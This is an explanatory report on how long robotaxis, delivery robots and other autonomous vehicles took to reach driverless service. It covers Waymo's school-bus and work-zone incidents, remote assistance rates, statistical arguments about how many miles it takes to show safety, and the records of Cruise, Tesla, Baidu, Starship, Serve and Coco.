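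Several people's errors can combine, as they did when a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus on a remote worker's advice. On a road like this one, Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes the incident, which happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus illegally. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went past. The assistant replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

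The car behaved correctly until a remote human assistant advised it. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) reports that the car queried the assistant because other vehicles were passing the bus, so lawbreaking by human drivers had reduced the software's confidence in its correct reading of the scene. It seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture, a possibility that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised. Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is about 0.15 seconds, and a bus takes much longer than that to load children.

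Bad advice was only part of the problem. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The January case came after that update. The rule about school buses is simple, but following it requires recognising the bus, its lights and its stop arms from every angle, and staying stopped even when other drivers go past.

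Police officers and road crews can also suspend the normal rules of a road. An officer may wave traffic through a red light, and a crew may send cars onto the wrong side of the road. The car then has to follow a gesture or a row of cones, even though the traffic light and painted lines are much easier to detect. In a work zone, the map is wrong and the old lane markings may still be visible. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars drove into work zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety".

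Rules can also conflict. A driver at a red light with an ambulance behind has to stay behind the stop line and also get out of the way. Some rules are deliberately vague. California forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the conditions, which leaves the driver to decide what that means in light rain outside a school. Engineers have to turn such phrases into numbers that the law does not specify.

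### A blocked lane

Delivery vans in cities often block the only lane on their side of a two-way street, and a robotaxi has to enter the oncoming lane to get past. The law in many places allows this when it is safe but doesn't specify how large a gap the robotaxi needs.

The software must first determine whether the van is parked or queuing at a red light, since the two look almost the same from behind. A car that pulls out around a queue could face oncoming traffic with no room to move back into its lane. Hazard lights, an open door or an empty driver's seat suggest that the van is parked, and the map shows whether there is a traffic light ahead.

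Next, the robotaxi needs a gap in oncoming traffic. If it has to travel 40 metres in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, it needs 8 seconds, or 11 with a 3-second margin. An oncoming car at 30 miles per hour covers nearly 150 metres in 11 seconds, so the robotaxi has to see at least that far past the van, and may have to edge out to do so.

Traffic engineers have a standard formula for how long it takes for such a gap to appear. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the gap must last τ seconds, the average wait is (e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ) / λ. It grows very quickly with traffic:

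| Oncoming cars per minute | Average wait for an 11-second gap | Average wait for an 8-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 1 minute 43 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 30 | 7 minutes 56 seconds | 1 minute 39 seconds |

The 3-second margin adds little waiting time on a quiet street, but on a busy one it lengthens the wait from under two minutes to almost eight, while angry drivers line up behind the car. A company can't fix this by adjusting the margin, because any margin that is comfortable in heavy traffic will sometimes leave the car stuck.

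Human drivers rarely wait eight minutes, because somebody lets them through. They edge out, catch an oncoming driver's eye, and go when the other car slows down. To negotiate like this, a robotaxi has to judge whether an oncoming car is slowing to give way or for some other reason.

Google got one of these judgements wrong in February 2016. One of its test cars in Mountain View, California, was at the edge of a wide lane and had to move back towards the middle to avoid sandbags around a storm drain. The software predicted that a bus approaching from behind would slow down, and the person in the driver's seat expected the same. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side at about 2 miles per hour. Google then changed the software to predict that buses would yield less often.

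If the robotaxi still can't find a way past the van, it can ask a remote assistant to suggest a path, which it must then check against its own sensor data. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Requests of this kind become rarer as the software improves. In the same collection of letters, Motional, another American developer, wrote that stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026, after it had improved lane changes and other manoeuvres. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't measure how far the total fell.

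### Speed and safe places to stop

The warehouse robot Proteus moves at about 4 km/h. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes about as hard as a car, it stops within 65 centimetres. A car with the same reaction time and braking needs about 15 metres at 25 miles per hour and about 75 metres at 65. A robotaxi on a freeway at 65 miles per hour therefore has to recognise a stopped vehicle or a piece of debris from at least that far away to stop in time.

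Driverless mine trucks went into service twelve years before driverless cars, even though they are more than a hundred times heavier, because mines keep people out of their way. A heavy, fast vehicle is mainly a problem where it shares space with unprotected people.

The mine trucks could also stop whenever something went wrong, but a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash, block a fire engine or strand its passengers. On a freeway it needs a clear shoulder to stop on, and may have to cross several lanes of fast traffic to reach one.

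This helps to explain why motorways were among the last roads on which the public could ride without a driver, although they were the first on which researchers demonstrated long automatic drives, in 1995. Waymo opened freeway rides to ordinary passengers only in November 2025. It stopped them in spring 2026 for more than two months, resumed them at the end of July, and suspended them again nationwide after California's ban in November. Keeping to a lane on a motorway is easy most of the time, so it is easy to demonstrate with a person at the wheel. The rare failures happen at high speed, and a driverless car has to handle them alone.

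### Regulation, cost and expansion city by city

Regulation delayed robotaxi service in particular cities more than it delayed the technology. Arizona had almost no special requirements for driverless cars, yet Waymo took three years to get from its first driverless tests there to a public service. If permits had been the main obstacle, a company could have launched a service in Phoenix several years sooner.

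California was slower. It had no rules for driverless testing until 2018, and Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that this takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

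Waymo begins with the same steps in each new city. In Germany, for example, it planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The company then usually runs cars without drivers for its own employees, admits the public gradually and enlarges the service area. Waymo has become much faster at these steps with practice. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added that area in one week of October 2026, in and around Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Mapping is therefore unlikely to have kept Waymo in so few cities until 2024.

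Cost is a better explanation for that period, and it still limits growth. Waymo is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hong reports that this division had sales of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other businesses, but even if Waymo caused only half of the loss, it would have lost around $160 per ride at half a million rides a week. Part of the loss is investment in new cities and vehicles, which should pay off later if the cars stay busy.

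Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or cars may have been driving in new areas to prepare for opening service there. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, but they usually pay for those miles themselves.

Investors have so far been willing to fund robotaxi development. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Few companies could have raised that much, and several, including Uber and the Ford-backed Argo AI, gave up on building robotaxis before reaching driverless service.

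### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese operators

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, began in the middle of San Francisco instead of in a suburb. Its engineers argued that a car able to handle a dense city could handle anywhere else. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public there in 2022, before Waymo did so in the city.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a crash, but here it was the most harmful thing the car did, because the software didn't recognize that a person was underneath.

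California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise might have survived the crash alone, but it had also lost the trust of the officials whose permission it needed to operate.

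Tesla tried to avoid most of the cost of the usual approach by relying on cameras, without lidar or the same kind of detailed map, and by training its software on recordings from customers' cars. If this works, Tesla can enter a new city cheaply and could in principle convert millions of existing cars into robotaxis. But the software has to infer distances that lidar would measure directly, and the cars have fewer independent sensors to help detect a mistake.

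Tesla's results are recent and still small. It began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and started removing that employee from a few cars in January 2026. In August, Bonk (2026) still called progress slow in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides without staff in the cars, according to the Chinese technology news report *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). All seven cities are in Texas and Florida, which have little snow.

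*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. Its fleet averaged somewhat over 100,000 miles a week between those dates, while Waymo's now covers a million miles in just over a day. Waymo had driven 270 million autonomous miles by late September (Waymo, 2026). Tesla can build cars in large numbers, so it could catch up quickly if they prove safe enough without supervision, but a million miles is too few to show that they are.

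The cars Tesla's customers own are not autonomous in the sense used here, because the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla may start selling its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers wouldn't be able to use it.

In China, the search company Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo reached that number. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities and in the Gulf. The Chinese companies use lidar and detailed maps, as Waymo does, but their vehicles are much cheaper. Baidu said its RT6, which it designed as a robotaxi, costs under $30,000.

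Chinese city governments have generally opened one district at a time to robotaxis, often starting on the outskirts. A few have also installed cameras and other sensors at junctions that send data to passing cars, much as mines and warehouses equip their sites for robots, but on a more modest scale. These sensors are probably not essential, because the same companies now also operate in Abu Dhabi.

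Despite these differences, the companies took similar lengths of time:

| Company | Start of work on driverless cars | First driverless rides for the public | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2020 | 11 |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022 | 9 |
| Baidu | 2013 | 2022 | 9 |
| Tesla | 2016 | 2026 | about 9 |

Tesla's starting date, the year it announced that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, is debatable. Pony.ai, founded in 2016, was quicker, taking about seven years. Later companies could hire experienced engineers, buy cheaper lidar and use neural networks from the beginning, but this saved them only two to four years. The table leaves out companies that gave up, so it makes development look faster than it was.

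### How much people still help

The American companies wouldn't tell Markey's office how often their staff assist the cars, but California's regulator publishes partial figures for Waymo. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

If the rate is the same elsewhere, Waymo's cars make about 29,000 such stops in their 6 million miles a week, or 175 an hour. The 70 assistants on duty in February would each handle one about every 24 minutes. The real workload is higher, because assistants also answer questions from cars that are still moving and do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person replies.

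Waymo says in the same letter that requests per mile have fallen materially over time. The California figure, however, was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too short to disprove this, especially as Waymo was bringing back freeway rides and preparing new areas. But if the rate stays flat while the fleet grows to 20,000 cars, Waymo will need several times as many assistants.

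Cruise needed far more help. It told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars started a remote assistance session every four or five miles. This rate isn't directly comparable with California's, which counts stops instead of sessions, but the different definitions probably don't explain all of the fortyfold difference.

Tesla's remote staff drive a car directly only after it has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less and other kinds of help have failed. Waymo claims in its letter that Chinese companies also use remote driving. Since neither Tesla nor the Chinese operators publish how often they use it, their rides are harder to compare with Waymo's.

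Averages also don't show when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they passed through thousands of them. But some cars sent staff requests for confirmation before proceeding, and these arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams until Waymo suspended the service.

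## Rare road situations and the miles needed to show safety

Developers spent only part of the ten years between Google's difficult 100-mile routes and Waymo's public driverless service improving the recognition of pedestrians and other objects. They spent much of the rest on situations that a 100-mile route seldom includes, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

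### A simple model of the long tail

Suppose a car can meet 10 kinds of unusual situation that each occur once every 10,000 miles, 50 kinds once every 100,000 miles, 250 kinds once every million miles, and so on without end. Each group has five times as many kinds as the one before, but each kind is ten times rarer, so the group as a whole occurs half as often.

If a situation occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance that a fleet still hasn't met it after n miles is e^(−rn). Multiplying each rate by that chance and adding up the results gives the rate at which the fleet meets situations for the first time:

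| Miles already driven | Average distance to the next new kind of situation |
|---|---|
| None | 500 miles |
| 1 million | 3,000 miles |
| 10 million | 6,100 miles |
| 100 million | 12,100 miles |
| 1 billion | 24,300 miles |

After the first million miles, ten times as much driving only halves the rate at which new kinds of situation appear, and cutting that rate to a tenth takes about 2,100 times as much driving. After 270 million miles, a fleet that drives six million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would still meet about 350 new kinds of situation every week.

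These numbers are invented. If the number of kinds only doubled at each step, surprises would fall faster, and ten times as much driving would cut them fivefold. What counts as a new kind also depends on the software. A car that needs separate training for a mattress and a sofa has two situations to learn, while a car that steers around any large object has one. If a car dealt safely with 99% of the situations it had never met before, it would go 100 times further between failures than the table suggests, without any extra driving. Better transfer, meaning success with situations that were not in the training data, can therefore reduce failures more than many extra miles would.

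### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he attributed the long wait since then to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla achieved two or three nines in his five years there, or about one every two years.

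At that pace, going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to a 99.9999% success rate would take eight to twelve years. Most robotaxi companies needed about that long, although a different target would give a different total.

Karpathy's claim is that each nine takes the same amount of work, so a larger team could finish one in less time. The claim is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and nothing in the long-tail model implies it. If cars learned only by meeting each situation on the road, every nine would take far more work than the last. For the work to stay constant, engineers' tools have to improve about as fast as the remaining failures get rarer.

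Gaining several nines of reliability at once would count against the claim. Waymo has already done this for one component, cutting its pedestrian detection errors a hundredfold within months by changing its method. Patel made a broader objection, suggesting that much of the decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, which large AI models now supply from the start. Later uses of AI might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much the models really supplied, because they still had many gaps.

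Evidence from later robotaxi companies gives Karpathy some support, since they started with better tools and still saved only two to four years. A proper test would compare one company's failure rate on the same roads with its engineering effort over many years, but no company has published both.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A company also has to show that failures have become rare, and the rarer they are, the more driving this takes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving is needed.

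Take the best case, in which the cars have no fatal crash at all. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn) when r is small. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the company needs enough miles that a fleet with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

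In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the 2013 rate. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and if two died, about 580 million.

Even a clean record over that distance shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Other questions need far more driving:

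| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

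Google had 55 test cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the easiest test based on deaths and about 500 years to complete the hardest. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's current fleet could cover the 275 million miles needed for the easiest test in less than a year, but the 11 billion needed for the hardest would take about 35 years.

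*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This makes little difference to the 11-billion-mile estimate, because a fleet would have about 100 fatalities over that distance. It matters more if the cars are much safer than people. By an exact calculation, a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have an 87% chance of proving itself better than human drivers within about 580 million miles. A car that is only slightly safer than a person therefore needs more miles to prove it.

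### Simulation and less serious crashes

Simulation can shorten the wait because engineers can run a rare situation thousands of times, varying the speeds and positions, without driving millions of miles to find it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reran them in simulation with its software replacing each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

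But these were crashes that people had already had. The software could cause kinds of crashes that people don't, and engineers can't simulate a situation that nobody has thought of or recorded. A simulator may also be wrong about how other drivers would react, which matters a great deal when a car has to negotiate its way past a van.

The other shortcut is to count less serious crashes. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can collect useful evidence on them about 70 times sooner. But drawing conclusions about deaths from this evidence requires assuming that deaths fall about as much as injuries do. Waymo's own data suggest this assumption is shaky. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Because the mix of crashes is so different, the share that kill someone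 could be higher or lower than it is for human drivers.

### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. The company says they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

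Waymo gets its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It counts every crash in which its car touched something on the road, whoever was at fault, and uses police reports to identify serious injuries. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

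The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

The method gives these results, with 95% limits calculated from the Poisson distribution for the number of Waymo crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% limits |
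|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for Waymo's advantage. Even at the lower limit, its cars would have less than a sixth as many serious crashes as human drivers. The limits don't account for error in the benchmark. Random error should be small because the benchmark rests on billions of miles of human driving, but Waymo could have made mistakes in building it.

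Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance. Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million needed even with no deaths, and it has had at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

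### Objections to Waymo's figures

Most of the analysis comes from Waymo or its partners, and critics quoted by the news site Quartz want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, but Waymo took part in that study too.

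Waymo records a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report, and outsiders can't easily check these crashes. In March, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave a 92% reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles, which also comes to about three crashes at the same benchmark rate. Either the next 100 million miles added no serious crashes, or some police reports hadn't arrived. If three more crashes were serious, the reduction over the full distance would be 90%, so many reports would have to be missing to change the conclusion.

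The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on what the figures mean. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and it is reasonable to want a robotaxi to drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles sober people drive. As a rough check, Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Cutting the expected number of serious crashes by 41% would leave 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer. That probably overcorrects, since alcohol tends to play a smaller part in nonfatal crashes.

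Waymo's cars also drive many of their miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is convincing for injuries in general, but it doesn't show how much empty seats contributed to the 95% figure for serious injuries.

The figures come from mapped streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Comparing Waymo's cars with people who drive in the same places is fairer, but it can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. None of those places gets much snow, and Waymo has left freeways out of the figures because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

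### Failures that crash rates miss

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anyone. In November 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses that were loading children, and said the cars were now better than human drivers at avoiding this. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by January 2026.

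On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. In an earlier case in Austin, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

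Waymo could still be right that people are worse. In the January case when a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, five human drivers passed the same bus. But a fleet can repeat a mistake far more often than one driver. When NHTSA first opened an investigation in October 2025, after an incident in Georgia, it reasoned that Waymo's two million miles a week made similar incidents likely, and the violations in Austin soon confirmed this.

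Waymo also had trouble with closed freeway lanes, and again its first fix was not enough. In June 2026, while its freeway rides were suspended, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after its cars had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times. After service resumed, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

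California's freeway ban followed within a week. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet twice on the same day. One recall dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

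Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not have affected the company's crash figures even if they had included freeways. A car that repeatedly drives among road workers without hitting anyone has the same crash record as one that stays away from them.

Crash rates also leave out harm from cars that block the road. City officials had documented dozens of cases of autonomous vehicles stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic before California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco in August 2023. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that emergency crews had warned of delays to police and fire services. If a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the death would not appear in the crash data.

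A single cause can also stop many cars, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when requests for confirmation overwhelmed Waymo's staff. A California regulator then began looking into the stalled cars. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was an "operational management failure", not a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

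The Poisson calculation behind Waymo's confidence limits assumes that crashes are independent. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, but the cars share software and remote staff, so a power cut or a bad update can affect hundreds of them at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire. A fleet could have an excellent average safety record for years before such an event.

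## Delivery robots, rovers and underwater vehicles in open terrain

Robots on pavements took about half as long as robotaxis to become autonomous, and vehicles were already steering themselves on Mars and surveying the seabed before the first robotaxi carried a passenger. Nobody arranged these places for robots, so the time to autonomy does not depend on disorder alone. Robots that drive fast across rough country have taken longer than robotaxis.

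### Pavement delivery robots

Ahti Heinla got the idea for Starship Technologies' delivery robot after entering a NASA competition to build a machine that could collect samples on Mars. Starship's *Our Journey* dates the company's founding to July 2014, its first prototype to that August, and its first tests in European cities to 2015. In 2018 the company began a commercial grocery service in Milton Keynes, an English town with many paths separate from its roads. It also dates its first commercial "Level 4" driving to that year. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself in the conditions it was designed for, without needing a person ready to take over.

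| End of year | Starship deliveries to date | Places served |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22,500 | 5 |
| 2020 | 957,000 | 27 |
| 2022 | 4.2 million | 45 |
| 2024 | 7.1 million | 100 |
| 2025 | 9.6 million | 270 |

Starship Technologies passed 10 million deliveries in April 2026, with more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. Starship's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the robots had travelled 22 million kilometres and made about 200 million road crossings, or about 2.2 km and 20 crossings per delivery.

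Serve began in 2017 as a project inside the delivery company Postmates and announced Level 4 robots in January 2022, five years later. Coco, founded in 2020, "started with remote drivers," its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Marketplace (2023). Employees at home steered the robots with Xbox controllers. This remote driving let Coco start its business almost at once and supplied data for training the software. Coco Robotics (2026) announced a shift to "full autonomy" in February 2026, six years after the company's founding and after more than 500,000 deliveries.

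### How much people help the robots

Starship Technologies' statements make it hard to tell how closely its robots are supervised. Its *7 million deliveries and counting* reports "over 99% autonomy", with remote assistants on standby, but its *Who we are* describes the robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". Constant monitoring by someone ready to take over would rule out autonomy, but nobody could be ready to steer fifty robots at once. Whether the robots count as autonomous from 2018 therefore depends on how many each assistant was watching.

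The 99% figure is also ambiguous. If people control the robots for 1% of the distance, they steer for about 22 metres per delivery. If people step in at 1% of crossings, about 18% of deliveries need help, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors, says that remote supervisors watch by video and can help at crossings or when a robot can't get past something. On some pavements the robots drive without anyone overseeing their movement, so one supervisor can handle several deliveries. The company says it keeps people involved because a machine that never needs a person takes "substantially more time and capital investment" than one that occasionally does.

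In spring 2025, Coco's remote pilots still took over at busy junctions and construction zones, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025). A fair estimate for delivery robots is four to six years from the start of work to driving without constant human control, with some human help at crossings. Robotaxi companies needed seven to eleven years, but their vehicles had to handle every junction.

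### Why a light, slow robot can start earlier

A pavement robot does much less damage than a car when it hits something. A Starship robot weighs about 38 kg without cargo and travels at about 6.4 km/h, which gives it about 60 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500 kg car at 25 miles per hour has about 94,000 joules, some 1,500 times as much. The robot could still knock over a frail person, but it is very unlikely to kill one.

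Low speed also reduces how much the robot has to predict. Assuming the same reaction time and braking, a Starship robot would stop in about 1.1 metres, compared with about 15 for a car at 25 miles per hour. The car must therefore predict what a pedestrian will do over the next few seconds, while the robot can react once the pedestrian moves. Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* describes a simple rule in which the robot slows down when an object is beside it and stops when one is in front. A robotaxi that followed this rule would often block traffic, and it can't always stop safely on a fast road.

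Stopping is also a good response to a breakdown. Serve Robotics' robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, electronics or computer fails. The company's *Form 10-K* for 2024 gives another reason for stopping: the data networks used for remote supervision frequently slow down or drop out.

A delivery robot company can therefore start service with far less evidence of safety than a self-driving car company. Starship's robots had travelled 130,000 km (about 81,000 miles) by the end of 2018. Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for cars, 275 million miles without a death, is over 3,000 times as far. If the worst likely accident is a bruise or a broken wrist, cities don't need statistics about deaths before they allow a trial.

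Road crossings are the exception, because the robot enters the path of cars and can't safely stop halfway. Its low speed makes this harder. At 6.4 km/h, it takes between five and six seconds to cross a 10-metre road. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers about 75 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect cars at least that far away. To make crossing easier, Starship maps crossing points before it opens an area and lets robots cross nowhere else. "If in doubt, the robot will not cross," it says. Its fleet makes more than 125,000 crossings a day, so one dangerous mistake per million crossings would mean one about every eight days.

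The newest robots give up part of this advantage by travelling faster. Serve's can reach 11 miles per hour. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that the Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on roads and in bike lanes. *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles*, by Coco Robotics, gives the weight of the company's robots as 100 pounds. At that weight and top speed, a Coco 2 would have about 13 times the kinetic energy of a Starship robot and nearly five times the stopping distance. The higher speed lets Coco offer faster deliveries, but the company also faces more of the problems of a self-driving car.

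### Stuck robots and blocked pavements

Rivière and Denain report that wheeled delivery robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Jones walked around New York after a blizzard and found paths covered by piles of snow that a Coco robot would need legs to climb. When a Serve robot is damaged or has too little battery to get home, an employee has to fetch it.

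A robot that stops as a precaution can also endanger other people. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. She wrote that the traffic lights were changing and that she had to force her chair over the kerb. The robot was apparently waiting to cross. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot trial afterwards.

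A delivery robot can block a wheelchair user even when it isn't on a ramp. Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes a robot 57 cm wide. On a pavement 1.2 metres wide, it leaves at most 63 cm, too little for many wheelchairs. San Francisco restricted delivery robots after residents complained about congestion and accessibility, and Serve now lists disability-access claims among its business risks. Obstruction is a better argument for regulating pavement robots than collisions are, and better obstacle detection alone won't prevent it. The robot has to recognise that someone needs the space it occupies, then move out of the way.

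### Where delivery robots have caught on

Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would leave American university campuses to concentrate on grocery delivery in cities. In the announcement, Heinla said that "closed, controlled environments" had been the right foundation in 2018, which supports the usual view that structure helps. But Starship didn't need a closed site to begin, since it had piloted takeaway deliveries in London in 2017 and its Milton Keynes service ran in a public town from the start.

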